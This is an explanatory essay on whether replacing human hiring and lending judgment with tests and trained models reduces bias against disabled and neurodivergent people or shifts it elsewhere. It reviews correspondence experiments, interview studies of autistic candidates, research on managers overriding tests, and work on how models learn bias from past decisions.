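# Does replacing human discretion with algorithms reduce bias against atypical people, or redistribute it?

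## What bias against an atypical person is and how it is measured

Employers, lenders, universities and online platforms judge people they barely know, and many now hand part of that job to software. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 90% for the share of US employers that use algorithms to screen or rank applicants. In consumer lending, according to *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025), machine learning models now often approve and price loans, as loan officers once did. Supporters hope that a fixed procedure will treat people impartially. Others expect it to repeat old prejudices or add new ones, and the concern is especially serious for people who look, speak, behave or have lived differently from most.

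An autistic man applies for a job as a data analyst. He knows the work, but in the interview he answers slowly and looks at the table, and the manager turns him down. A year later, the employer replaces the interview with an online test and hires the top scorers. Would he now be more likely to get the job?

The manager had discretion, the freedom to weigh the evidence case by case. The test is a mechanical rule, a fixed procedure that always turns the same inputs into the same decision. Such rules range from a cut-off mark to a trained model. The applicant is neurodivergent, meaning his mind works differently from most people's, as happens with autism, ADHD or dyslexia. He is also atypical in a wider sense, because he behaves differently from most people the manager deals with. Appearance, history or records can also make someone atypical, so a wheelchair user and a person with a five-year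 gap in employment after an illness may both be atypical applicants. Whether someone is atypical depends on who is evaluating them, so a deaf applicant is atypical to most hearing interviewers but probably not to a deaf one.

### Why atypical people are hard to find in the data

Disabled people are the main case, and they are hard to treat as a single statistical group. Trewin (2018), in *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities*, points out that disabilities differ in kind and severity, change over time and often occur in combination. A machine learning model learns patterns from many similar examples, and a person with a rare combination of traits resembles few of them. Developers often discard such people's data as errors, or choose a simple model that fits them badly.

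The usual way to fix a performance gap between groups is to add examples of the group for which the system does worse. When researchers found that face analysis software made far more errors on Black women than on white men, IBM balanced the training data of its own system and cut the disparity about tenfold. Trewin doubts that this would work as well for disability, because there are "so many forms and degrees" of it. Binns and Kirkham similarly object in *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness* (2021) that standard fairness methods treat race, gender and disability each as a uniform category, and that this assumption fails worst for disability. *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), a review of the field, found only eight papers on algorithmic discrimination against disabled people.

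Most datasets also don't record who is disabled. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) forbids employers to ask applicants. From 2013, federal contractors had to invite applicants to state whether they had a disability, until the US Department of Labor's *Modifications to the Regulations Implementing Section 503 of the Rehabilitation Act* (2026) ended the requirement on the ground that the ADA prohibits the question. The answers may have been of little use anyway. One disabled man who wrote to the department in support of the change said that many employees with non-obvious disabilities, himself included, often chose not to disclose them. He cited stigma and little trust that disclosure would change anything.

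Researchers can sometimes work around missing data on race. Race is missing for about 60% of the 3.4 million applicants whom Bommasani and colleagues studied, but that still leaves more than a million people to compare. Coots and colleagues estimated each borrower's race from surname and location. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) showed that an auditor who relies on such estimates can often establish only a range within which the true disparity lies, and it showed how to calculate that range. Surnames don't indicate whether someone has dyslexia or autism. This is much of the reason the strongest studies of automated decisions concern race or gender. Their results cannot be assumed to hold for disabled people without further evidence.

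### Quality, penalty and noise

An interviewer's mark, a test result and a model's output are all scores, and it helps to split a score into parts:

score = true quality + penalty + noise

True quality is how well the person would do the job. The penalty is the average amount by which a group's scores fall below its true quality, so it enters the sum as a negative number. Noise is error that varies from person to person and has no fixed direction. In the analyst's case, true quality is the sound work he would produce, the penalty is what interviewers generally take off autistic candidates' scores for avoiding eye contact, and noise is the error caused by the manager's bad night's sleep.

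Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, builds a general model of selection from the same three parts. Adding the parts is a simplification, but it is good enough for most purposes. In *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2018), Kleinberg and Raghavan instead assume that the evaluator perceives a candidate's quality as its true value divided by a number greater than one. If that number is 1.25, a candidate worth 100 appears to be worth 80 and a candidate worth 50 appears to be worth 40, so the best candidates lose the most points.

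Penalty and noise are separated because they respond to different remedies. An employer can reduce noise by asking more people and averaging their marks, but averaging does not reduce an error they all make. Arbuzov considers twelve evaluators whose training is so similar that their individual biases correlate at 0.9. Averaging their marks cuts noise to 0.29 of one person's, but it removes bias only about as well as 1.1 independent evaluators would, so the panel becomes more confident while staying nearly as wrong.

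A mechanical rule reduces noise more than a panel does, because it gives the same answer to the same case every time. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, that an organisation might replace a fairly simple judgment with a rule or an algorithm for this reason. He also said that total error, measured as mean squared error, equals bias squared plus noise squared.

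Suppose the employer hires anyone who scores 65 or more, and the analyst's true quality is 70. Interviewers underrate him by 8 points on average, and their marks scatter around 62 with a standard deviation of 6. By Kahneman's formula, their typical error on him is 10 points. He still scores 65 or more about three times in ten. Now the employer trains a model on the interviewers' past marks, and the model reproduces the 8-point penalty without the scatter. The typical error drops from 10 to 8, so the employer can truthfully report that the new method is more accurate. But the analyst now scores 62 every time and never gets the job. A second autistic candidate, with a true quality of 75, benefits from the change, because she passed a little less than two times in three under the interviewers and now always passes. Both still need a true quality 8 points higher than other candidates do to be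 hired.

*On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) shows that an evaluator who penalizes neither of two groups may still select them at different rates if the scores are noisier for one. This matters for people with thin or unusual records, whose scores may be noisier.

Kahneman thinks that bias, unlike noise, can show up in a single decision, as when an employer rejects a woman because she is a woman. This is true when the motive is clear. But the penalty defined above is an average, and the rejected analyst usually can't tell whether he was rejected because of that penalty or because the interviewer was in a bad mood.

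A procedure may also measure the wrong thing. Trewin gives the example of an online test that uses the time taken as a sign of skill. An applicant who uses a screen reader, software that reads the screen aloud, takes longer, particularly if the test's designers did not make it fully accessible. Neither prejudice nor luck explains her result, because no one has marked her down and she would probably be slow again if she retook the test. Her extra time reflects the software she uses, not her skill. One could count the loss as a "penalty", since it pushes her score below her true quality, but removing every prejudiced manager from the process would not fix it.

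Training examples can make a model go wrong in the same way. Pymetrics, the vendor in the study by Bommasani and colleagues, scores applicants on how they play a set of online games. For each job, it trains a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees play from how random people in its database play. The score therefore measures how closely an applicant's play resembles that of current staff. If hardly any of the staff are autistic, an autistic applicant who would do the job well may not play like them.

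Disability complicates the idea of true quality too. Trewin follows the United Nations convention on disability rights in treating disability as a mismatch between a person and their surroundings. On this view, how well someone would do a job depends partly on how the employer sets it up. An accommodation is a change to a test, job or procedure that lets a disabled person show or use their ability. It can raise the quality that the score is supposed to measure.

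### How researchers measure it

No one observes true quality directly, so each way of measuring bias has to get round that somehow.

In a correspondence experiment, researchers send employers matched applications that differ in one trait and compare the replies. Because the qualifications are equal, the average difference in replies over enough applications is a fair estimate of the penalty for that trait. Trewin cites a field study by Ameri and colleagues in which cover letters that disclosed a spinal cord injury or Asperger's syndrome drew 26% fewer positive responses from employers, although neither was likely to affect productivity in the job. The method measures little beyond the first reply. It also holds the written record fixed, so it misses any effect that earlier discrimination had on that record. Bohren, Hull and Imas call this indirect effect systemic discrimination in their paper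 of the same name, and have designed a different kind of experiment to detect it.

The impact ratio uses data on real applicants and divides one group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. If an employer selects 30 of 100 disabled applicants and 50 of 100 others, the ratio is 0.30 divided by 0.50, or 0.6. The EEOC (1978), the US federal agency for employment discrimination, and other agencies issued guidelines under which a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, although the agencies may discount a gap based on small numbers. Under Section 6 of the eCFR's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), an employer whose unscored procedure, such as an informal interview, has an adverse impact should either remove that impact or switch to a scored procedure and validate it. The guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic group, but not duties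 under the Rehabilitation Act not to discriminate on the basis of disability, so employers have had no comparable reason to compute the ratio for disabled applicants. They may soon have less reason to compute it for anyone, since a proposal to withdraw the guidelines has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

The ratio is also unstable when a group is small. Trewin imagines 1,000 applicants, 50 of them disabled, competing for 20 places on a shortlist. Equal selection rates would put one disabled person on the list. If that person narrowly misses out, the ratio for disabled applicants falls from exactly 1 to 0. If two disabled people are selected, the ratio for non-disabled applicants drops to about 0.47. Pooling more cases makes the ratio more stable but can hide differences within the pool. Across all of pymetrics'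 clients, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, a ratio of 0.90, which is too high to be flagged. Bommasani and colleagues analyzed each job separately and found adverse impact against Black applicants in about one in ten of the positions they could test. Pooling all disabled people together could similarly conceal a test that shuts out everyone who uses a screen reader.

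A low ratio does not prove a penalty either. Coots and colleagues note that a group's low approval rate may reflect real differences in creditworthiness. Distinguishing a penalty from real differences requires comparing scores with what people later did.

Predictive accuracy is how closely scores track later results, such as job performance or loan repayment. A single overall figure is weak evidence about a small group. In Trewin's example, the test could rank the 50 disabled applicants in random order and still look accurate across all 1,000 applicants. The employer also usually learns the results only for people it hired.

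A risk score is calibrated across groups if people given the same score have the outcome at the predicted rate, whatever their group. For example, among borrowers to whom a model assigns a 10% risk of default, about 10% of the women and about 10% of the men should default. Coots and colleagues tested this on a personal loan platform. The lender withheld its own risk score, so they trained a model on the same variables. That model overstated the risk of women and understated that of Black borrowers. Their audit did not cover disability.

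Calibration can also miss bias against the strongest members of a group. A model that gave every autistic applicant the average score for autistic applicants would be perfectly calibrated for them, but it would not distinguish the strongest applicants from the rest. A milder version happens when an evaluator knows that its information about a group is poor. *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (2020) models a university whose estimates for such a group cluster around the group's average, which gives strong students little chance to stand out.

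### Reducing bias or redistributing it

Suppose the employer does replace the interview with the test, and autistic applicants' selection rate rises. There are three things that might have happened.

Bias may have fallen, with the average gap shrinking because autistic applicants get scores closer to their true quality while no one else's scores become less accurate.

The gap may have moved to another group or another stage of hiring. A timed test with long written questions could help the autistic analyst but hurt dyslexic applicants who read slowly, and an employer that checked only autistic applicants would record a success. Or the analyst could pass the test and then be rejected by the same manager in a final meeting, which the employer would miss if it counted test passes instead of hires. Gaps can also accumulate across stages, as Bohren and colleagues found in a field experiment on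 racial discrimination over several rounds of hiring.

The total harm may also stay the same but fall repeatedly on fewer people. If ten employers each wrongly reject 10 of the same 100 disabled applicants, and make their mistakes independently, each applicant loses one job in ten on average. When all ten use the same model, the same 10 people lose every job and the other 90 lose none. Each employer's impact ratio is the same in both cases. Bommasani and colleagues found signs of this pattern, with more applicants rejected everywhere they applied than chance would predict.

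Bias is redistributed when a gap moves elsewhere or when harm becomes concentrated on the same people, even if the measure the employer tracks improves. Detecting concentrated harm requires records that follow the same people across employers. The pymetrics data follows people across 156 employers, but its only demographic fields are gender, race and country.

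## How human evaluators mark down disabled and neurodivergent people

Whether a test or a model treats disabled applicants better than a manager does depends on how managers treat them now. Correspondence experiments give the clearest evidence of this at the first stage of hiring. The evidence on interviews is weaker, and nearly all of it concerns autistic people.

### Replies to written applications

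In *The Disability Employment Puzzle* (2018), Ameri, Schur and colleagues sent applications from fictional candidates for 6,016 advertised accounting jobs in the United States. They chose accounting because most of its core tasks are technical. A third of the cover letters mentioned a spinal cord injury, a third mentioned Asperger's syndrome, a diagnosis now included in autism, and the rest mentioned no disability. Candidates who mentioned a disability said it did not interfere with their work. Every candidate described volunteering for a disability organization, so the volunteering could not explain a difference in replies.

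Employers showed interest in 6.58% of candidates without a disability and 4.87% of those with one, the 26% gap that Trewin cites. The gap was almost the same for candidates with a spinal cord injury and autistic candidates. A spinal cord injury does not affect how someone gets on with colleagues, so Ameri and colleagues concluded that employers were reluctant to hire disabled people in general, not just worried about autistic people's social skills.

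The 26% counts any sign of interest, including a request for more documents. According to the 2015 working paper on the same experiment, invitations to interview were only 11% lower, a gap that could be due to chance. Disclosing a disability lowered the rate of employer interest by 2.57 percentage points for candidates with an accounting licence and six years of experience, and by 0.86 points for recent graduates. An older French experiment instead found a smaller gap among highly qualified candidates. Employers were 1.78 times as likely to respond well to able-bodied candidates as to candidates with paraplegia when both were highly qualified, and 3.2 times as likely when both were modestly qualified. The American gap was largest at private companies with fewer than 15 employees, which the ADA does not cover. The law may be protecting applicants at larger firms, though small firms differ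 from large ones in many other ways.

A small penalty in scores can cause a large gap in replies when employers reply to few applicants. Suppose that employers score applications on a bell curve and reply to everyone above a cut-off. If they reply to 6.58% of non-disabled applicants and 4.87% of disabled applicants, they are marking disabled applicants down by only about 0.15 standard deviations. Because the cut-off is so high, this penalty reduces replies to disabled applicants by a quarter. If employers replied to half of the non-disabled applicants, the same penalty would reduce replies to disabled applicants by only about 12%.

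Most other experiments have found larger gaps than Ameri and colleagues did. IZA World of Labor's *Hiring discrimination across vulnerable groups* reports that disabled applicants receive 41% fewer positive replies on average, compared with 29% fewer for ethnic minorities and 34% fewer for older applicants. The figure is 46% for physical disabilities such as blindness or deafness, and 38% for mental disabilities, a category that includes autism and past depression. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) uses the 41% as its human benchmark and reports a gap of 6% for language models.

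The average is uncertain, though. *The State of Hiring Discrimination* (Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert, 2021), an earlier version of the analysis behind it, put the gap at 44%, with a confidence interval from about 10% to 65%. *Different Market, Same Treatment?* (Devos, Lippens and colleagues, 2026) pooled correspondence studies of hiring and rental housing, but only 37 covered health and disability, compared with 223 on race and ethnicity. It found no significant difference between how landlords and employers treated disabled applicants.

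The experiments could overstate or understate discrimination. Employers sometimes leave requirements out of an advertisement, so a few of the rejected candidates may have been less suitable. But some employers never read the cover letter, so they don't learn of the disability, and their replies make the measured gap smaller than the one facing applicants whose disability the employer notices.

### What interviewers react to

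Some autistic people never get as far as applying. *Access to employment*, a British study of hiring, notes that many people find jobs through contacts, and that autistic people tend to have smaller social networks. It adds that employers often reuse generic job descriptions asking for "communication" or "team-working" skills, which may deter autistic people who take them literally.

Applicants who get a reply usually face an interview, which rewards what psychologists call impression management, or shaping how you come across. This depends partly on what applicants say, and partly on their tone of voice, eye contact and gestures, which often differ in autistic people.

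The University of Vermont's *Seeing is Disliking* (2023) summarizes an experiment in which Whelpley and May compared how people judged job candidates on video and in transcripts. Thirty American college students, half of them autistic, each gave a five-minute speech on why they were right for their dream job. Another 151 students watched the speeches on video and 158 read transcripts. Neither group knew which candidates were autistic. The viewers thought the autistic candidates equally qualified but far more awkward, less likeable and less trustworthy, and were less willing to hire them. The readers preferred the autistic candidates and thought them better qualified.

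The video result is good evidence that behaviour affects the decision separately from perceived ability, since the viewers saw no difference in qualifications and still chose the others. It is weaker evidence that the behaviour is irrelevant to the work, because nobody in the experiment went on to do a job, so the ratings could not be compared with actual job performance.

Norris, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of autistic and non-autistic adults in employment interviews*, looked more closely at what viewers notice, using recordings of complete mock interviews with 14 autistic and 18 non-autistic adults. In their first study, 90 people with little experience of interviewing each watched one recording. They rated the autistic candidates' eye contact and gestures as less natural, their voices as more monotonous, and the candidates themselves as less composed and less focused.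 Ratings of how clear and coherent the candidates' speech was did not differ significantly between the two groups. Viewers were also less willing to start a conversation with the autistic candidates, sit next to them or live near them.

The second study used another 90 raters, most of whom had interviewed people for jobs. Each watched one candidate on video and read the transcript of another. Non-autistic candidates' average confidence rating was 1.64 from the transcript and 2.25 from the video, and their average communication rating was 1.57 and 2.36. Autistic candidates' confidence rating rose from 1.29 to 1.54 and their communication rating from 1.17 to 1.40, but these increases could be chance. So the video raised the non-autistic candidates' ratings much more than the autistic candidates', whereas in Whelpley and May's experiment it seemed to lower the autistic candidates' ratings. The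 difference matters little to an autistic candidate competing for a single post, because a non-autistic rival moves ahead either way.

Raters can form these impressions in ten seconds, which is little time to learn about someone's work. Flower and colleagues (2021) showed 357 people ten-second clips of male candidates in a simulated interview, and varied whether the raters learned of an autism diagnosis. *How Long Does it Last?* (May, Whelpley and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the studies in which raters saw autistic candidates less favourably and were less inclined to hire them.

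In a 1978 experiment that Norris and colleagues cite, a candidate acted out several behaviours together, including little eye contact and a flat voice, and the researchers concluded that people who behave like this are more likely to be rejected. The evidence on real autistic people is less clear. *The Behavioral Presentation of Autistic Adults in a Forensic Interview* cites a study that coded eye contact, repetitive movement and emotional expression in video testimony from 30 autistic and 29 non-autistic witnesses, and found no significant differences between the groups. May and colleagues conclude from other work that raters react to a person's overall presentation. If so, coaching people on behaviours such as eye contact will not remove the penalty, and autistic candidates would have to hide their traits during an interview that is already stressful.

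### When transcripts help and when they don't

If autistic people are turned down for jobs because of how they look and sound, an employer could hide those cues from whoever makes the decision. Whelpley and May's results with transcript readers suggest that this would work very well, but another experiment found a large gap even when evaluators had only written material.

Maras, Norris and colleagues (2020), in *Ameliorating the disadvantage for autistic job seekers*, interviewed 25 autistic and 25 non-autistic adults in England, using ordinary questions such as "What are some of your strengths?" Four professionals with long experience of recruitment read only the transcripts, without knowing who was autistic. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave the autistic candidates' answers an average of 3.41 and the others' 3.91, a difference of about one standard deviation. They also thought the autistic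 candidates less likeable and harder to work with. In a study by Sasson and colleagues, described in *The role of interpersonal synchrony in forming impressions*, people judged mock auditions for a television show. They rated autistic people lower from audio, video and still pictures, but not from transcripts.

The most plausible explanation for the disagreement is that the studies questioned candidates differently. Whelpley and May told candidates exactly what to talk about and gave them five minutes to prepare, whereas Maras and colleagues asked open questions and expected an immediate answer. An interviewer who asks "What experience do you have of managing high workloads?" wants an example, an account of what the candidate did and a good outcome, without saying so. An autistic candidate may answer the literal question instead, and a transcript records that answer unchanged. Norris and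 colleagues (2024) make the same point about Whelpley and May's instructions.

Maras and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the questions. About six months later, 21 people from each group came back for a second interview. For the workload question, interviewers now asked candidates to think of a time when they had many tasks and little time, then to say what the situation was, what strategies they used and whether these worked. Candidates answered one part at a time, with a printed copy of the question in front of them. Ratings improved for both groups, but more for the autistic candidates, and the gap between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

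Among those who returned, the gap shrank from 0.85 standard deviations to 0.62 but did not disappear. With so few people, the remaining gap just missed the usual threshold for significance. Everyone answered the adapted questions second, so practice may explain some of the improvement, though it is less clear why practice would help autistic candidates more. The raters still found the autistic candidates less likeable and harder to work with.

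Differences between the groups, rather than a penalty, may explain some of the original gap. The groups had similar ages and IQ scores, but 44% of the non-autistic candidates worked full time, compared with 4% of the autistic ones, so the non-autistic candidates may have had more recent examples to talk about. The non-autistic group also included far more women. But if employers have been turning autistic people away for years, their shortage of recent work is partly a result of earlier penalties.

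An employer that judges transcripts therefore removes reactions to candidates' faces and voices, but not the effect of the questions on their answers. To get the benefit that Whelpley and May found, it would probably have to make the questions clearer as well. Clearer questions are easier to recommend than judging transcripts because they improved the answers of both groups, and if an employer asks them of everyone, no candidate has to reveal a diagnosis to benefit.

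In some jobs, hiding behaviour discards useful information about a candidate. A transcript leaves out tone of voice, for example, which is part of the work in telephone sales. Hiding behaviour will also help some disabled people more than others. A person who stammers would probably benefit from a transcribed interview, but a person with dyslexia could do worse if the employer asked for written answers instead. None of these experiments tested either group.

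### Telling the evaluator about a diagnosis

Another approach is to leave the behaviour visible and explain it. An interviewer may think a candidate who looks at the table is not interested in the job, but knowing that the candidate is autistic gives the interviewer another explanation.

For *Disclosing an autism diagnosis improves ratings of candidate performance in employment interviews* (2023), Norris, Prosser and colleagues showed the recordings of the 14 autistic candidates to people with interviewing experience. One group knew nothing about the diagnosis, a second knew of it, and a third also read a short description of autism. Raters who knew of the diagnosis gave higher marks on all nine qualities, including competence, which rose from 1.85 to 3.12. Reading the description did not raise the marks further.

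The size of the rise is doubtful. The researchers describe a five-point scale, but candidates' average marks go as low as 0.00 without the diagnosis and as high as 4.67 with it. Probably one set of marks ran from 0 to 4 and the other from 1 to 5. If so, one point of every increase comes from the mismatched scales, and increases of 1.2 to 1.6 points shrink to between 0.2 and 0.6. The first group of raters also came from the earlier study, so the researchers did not randomly assign raters to be told about the diagnosis or not.

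Other experiments do find that disclosure helps, but they differ on why. Norris and colleagues (2023) report that in Flower and colleagues' study, ratings improved even when raters wrongly believed the candidate was autistic. This looks more like leniency towards anyone with the label than a better understanding of autistic behaviour. Raters may also want to appear fair. *Focusing on what matters* (2025) tested for this in mock interviews, partly with software that reads facial expressions, and found no sign of it. Its explanation is that unusual behaviour distracts raters from the candidate's qualifications, and that informing them about autism draws their attention back. This information had more effect when the candidate had not disclosed, which fits Norris and colleagues' finding that it adds little once raters know the diagnosis. In the second of the paper's two studies, disclosure helped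 only the candidate who came across as autistic.

May and colleagues tested whether the effect of training lasts. They gave 301 people about half an hour of video training on neurodiversity. Members of the public watched the recordings from Whelpley and May's experiment two weeks later, and students watched them two months later. This time, the raters knew which candidates were autistic. They still found the autistic candidates more awkward, but were as likely to hire them as the others. Because the study had no untrained group and every rater knew the diagnoses, its results cannot separate the effect of the training from that of disclosure.

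These interview studies are also less independent than they look, because they reuse participants. Whelpley and May's experiment and its successors all use the same 15 autistic students, and the studies by Maras, Norris and their colleagues all use the same 25 autistic adults. None of these participants has an intellectual disability. The raters also had nothing at stake, and saying you would hire someone is easier than working with them for years.

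The good results for disclosure seem to contradict Ameri and colleagues, whose invented candidates got a quarter fewer replies when they disclosed. One difference is when the employer finds out. A cover letter shows no unusual behaviour for the diagnosis to explain, so the diagnosis can only add a reason for doubt. In an interview the behaviour is already visible, and the diagnosis may excuse it. On this account, the autistic analyst who looks at the table would do best to disclose after getting the interview but before it starts. But Norris and colleagues (2023) cite a study of written descriptions that does not fit this explanation, because disclosure helped only when the person did *not* show certain autistic traits, such as sticking rigidly to a routine.

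A candidate who discloses also gives up private medical information and cannot take it back. May and colleagues cite a survey of 254 autistic adults in which those who had told their employers were more than three times as likely to have a job. That is weak evidence that telling employers gets people hired, since people without a job have had less opportunity to tell an employer. In another survey of 238 autistic adults, only a third of those who had told their supervisor thought the effect had been good. May and colleagues also cite research in which disclosure backfired because evaluators knew little about autism. That lack of knowledge may be common. *Understanding the barriers to hiring autistic people as perceived by employers*, a survey of British employers, found that the main obstacles included not knowing enough about autism or about how to adjust the hiring process. A candidate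 deciding whether to disclose usually cannot find out how much the interviewer knows.

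## What happens when a test or a model replaces the manager's choice

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of forecasting what people will do: the judgment of a professional, such as a psychologist or parole officer, and a formula or table applied to the evidence. Meehl found about twenty studies that had tried both, on questions such as who would finish a training course or reoffend after prison. In nearly all of them the formula did at least as well as the professional. Later research has mostly agreed. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, quote a 2001 survey by Hastie and Dawes, who concluded that expert judgments are "virtually never better than a mechanical judgment rule".

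Meehl also described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday night, but the professor breaks a leg that morning. The formula doesn't account for broken legs, so anyone who has heard about the accident can make a better prediction. Psychologists now use "broken leg" for any fact that is too rare to be in a formula's data but clearly changes the prediction.

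Atypical people can gain or lose when a manager is free to override a test because of something it missed. An applicant who uses a screen reader may do badly on a timed test, and a manager who knows why she was slow can help her by ignoring the time. The autistic analyst might do well on the same test but look at the table in a final meeting, and the manager may take this as a sign that the test overrated him. The manager may feel just as sure in both cases. Whether overrides help atypical people depends on how often managers are right when they think the test missed something.

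### When managers overrule a test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied this question at 15 firms that hired for simple service jobs, similar to data entry, test grading or call-centre work. The median worker left after 99 days, although the firms sometimes spent several weeks or more on paid training. The study therefore judged hires mainly by how long they stayed.

The firms introduced an online test, one location at a time. Applicants answered questions about their technical skills, personality, cognitive skills and how they would handle situations at work. The company that sold the test had compared earlier applicants' answers with their later performance on the job and used the results to rate each new applicant green, yellow or red. In the sample, 48% of applicants were green, 32% yellow and 20% red. The firms encouraged managers to use the ratings, but managers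 could still hire anyone they preferred.

Because locations started testing at different times, Hoffman and colleagues could compare workers hired with and without the test while controlling for differences between locations and changes over time. Workers hired with the test stayed just over 25% longer. Among those who had already left, the gain was about 14%. The share of workers who stayed at least a year rose by 7.5 percentage points.

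They then asked whether managers improved on the test by overruling it, and began with a simple model. A manager's payoff from hiring someone is

payoff = (1 − k) × value to the firm + k × something else

The "something else" could be a shared hobby, a preference for certain groups or a mistaken hunch, and k is how much it sways the manager, from 0 to 1. The manager also forms a private impression of the applicant's value, which may be accurate or poor. Managers with a high k will often overrule the test, and so will managers whose impressions are accurate, so we have to look at the quality of their hires to tell them apart. If managers overruled the test only when they knew better, those who did it more would hire better workers.

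The researchers counted overrides among all the applicants a manager was considering at one location in one month. Hiring a yellow applicant counted as one override for every green applicant left unhired, and hiring a red applicant counted as one for every yellow or green applicant left unhired. The override rate is the total divided by the largest number of overrides the manager could have made with the same applicants and vacancies. For example, a manager with three green and two yellow applicants who hires one of each has made two overrides, because two green applicants remain. Hiring both yellow applicants would have made six, so the override rate is one third. The average rate was 22%.

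Managers who overrode the test more often hired people who left sooner. Hires stayed about 6% less time when their manager's override rate was one standard deviation above average, even compared with hires of managers at the same location who had similar applicants. The researchers estimate that a firm staffed by managers at the 10th percentile of overrides would keep its workers about 15% longer than one staffed by managers at the 90th. The test also increased tenure by just over 25% at an average location, but by only about 9% where the override rate was one standard deviation higher.

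To check whether managers overruled the test because that month's green applicants happened to be weak, the researchers looked at applicants whom a manager passed over one month and hired later. Green applicants passed over for a red one stayed 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them, and yellow applicants passed over for a red one stayed 12% longer. Green applicants passed over for a yellow one stayed only 4% longer, a difference that could be due to chance. In the six firms with data on output per hour, managers who overruled the test more often did not hire more productive people, so they do not seem to have traded length of stay for faster work.

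A more serious weakness is that the data include hires but not job offers. If a green applicant turns down an offer and the manager then hires a yellow one, the study wrongly counts this as an override. The result held when the researchers kept only groups with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, where this error should be less common. The jobs also involved little teamwork, and managers generally did not supervise the people they hired. Hoffman and colleagues think a manager's private impressions may be more useful in complex jobs.

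These results don't show that overrides are bad for disabled applicants, because the study reports no results on disability and measures the average effect of overrides, which can hide a few very good ones. Suppose managers make 100 overrides, and 90 of them bring in workers who stay 10% less time than the people passed over. The other ten bring in applicants like the screen-reader user, who stay 30% longer. On average, the overrides reduce time in the job by 6%, but a firm that banned them for that reason would also lose the ten good ones.

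Length of stay is also a doubtful measure of a disabled worker's quality. Someone may leave after a month because the employer refused to provide a screen reader, and still be counted as a bad hire. If a manager had overruled the test to hire that person, the override would look like a mistake too.

### Why a harder test may not lower a group's chances

A test can improve hiring on average and still exclude a group that scores badly on it. In *Will Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?*, Autor and Scarborough (2004) looked for this effect at a national retail chain with 1,363 stores.

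Before June 1999, applicants filled in a short paper form and store managers phoned the ones they wanted to interview. Over the next year, the chain moved every store to an electronic application with a 100-question personality test. The test scored conscientiousness, agreeableness and extroversion. It sorted applicants by colour, as at the 15 firms, and rated the lowest quarter red. The chain strongly discouraged managers from hiring red applicants, who made up less than 1% of hires. Managers still chose whom to interview and hire from the rest.

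Black and Hispanic applicants scored significantly worse on the test than white applicants, but the racial mix of hires did not change. Workers hired with the test stayed 10% to 12% longer, and the increase was about as large for Black and Hispanic workers as for white workers.

Autor and Scarborough explain this with relative bias. Managers relied less on their own impressions once they had the test, so its effect on minority applicants depends on how it compares with those impressions. If managers already expected minority hires to leave sooner by about as much as the test predicted, the test gave them no new information about minority applicants as a group and only helped them choose better within each group.

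Suppose interviewers take 8 points off autistic applicants' scores, and an employer replaces the interviewers' judgment with a test. If the test takes off 3 points, it is still biased, but autistic applicants' chances improve. If it takes off 12, their chances fall. If it takes off 8, their chances stay roughly the same on average, although selection among them becomes more consistent. Whether the test harms a group therefore depends on how the group did before, and a low average score on the test is little evidence either way.

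Autor and Scarborough also conclude that the test and the managers were probably both unbiased. They base this on a simulation using the chain's data on scores, hiring and length of stay. This conclusion is weaker than the finding that the racial mix of hires did not change, because the mix would also have stayed the same if the test and the managers had penalized Black applicants equally. The simulation can distinguish the two cases only if length of stay is a fair measure of quality. If some stores treated Black workers worse, those workers may have left sooner for that reason.

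For an autistic applicant, the chain's system could be worse than either method alone. A test that rewards extroversion may give a low score to someone who honestly reports preferring to work alone, and those who pass must still interview with the manager. To see whether the test hurts autistic applicants, we would need to compare how they fare under the interview alone and under the test followed by the interview. Autor and Scarborough made this comparison for race and found no loss for minority applicants, but they did not make it for disability.

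### What a model learns from past decisions

An employer may instead train a model on its own records. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) shows that whether any bias among the managers in those records carries over to the model depends on what the model learns to predict.

The employer could train the model to predict whether a manager would hire an applicant, or how well the applicant would do the job. But the employer knows job performance only for people it hired. It can train the model on those people alone, or include all applicants and count each rejected one as a failure.

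An example shows how much this matters. Many applicants, some of them autistic, have the same résumé, and their true quality is spread evenly between 40 and 80. In the interview the manager learns exactly how good each one is. The manager hires most people who score at least 65 but hires autistic people only if they score at least 73. The model has access to the résumé and the diagnosis, but not to what the manager learned in the interview. For applicants with this résumé, its predictions would be:

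| What the model predicts | Other applicants | Autistic applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the manager would hire them | 37.5% | 17.5% |
| Job performance, counting rejected applicants as zero | 27.2 | 13.4 |
| Job performance, learned only from people hired | 72.5 | 76.5 |

In the top two rows, the model reproduces the manager's bias. In the bottom row, it favours autistic applicants because its data include only those who cleared the manager's higher bar. Their average quality is 76.5, so the model predicts 76.5 for everyone with the same résumé and diagnosis, although the true average for both groups is 60. The higher the manager sets the bar for autistic people, the more the model favours them. Rambachan and Roth call this "bias reversal".

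They tested the idea on records of police searches in New York, where the bias was that police searched Black people too readily. They simulated different amounts of bias by removing some searches from the data. As the simulated bias grew, a model trained only on the results of searches placed fewer Black people in the riskier half, while models trained in the other two ways placed more there.

Bias reversal requires several conditions. The biased person must know something useful that the data leave out, such as how well the applicant interviewed, and the records must measure performance fairly. If supervisors mark down autistic staff for being awkward, the model will predict that autistic people do the job badly, even if it trains only on people who were hired.

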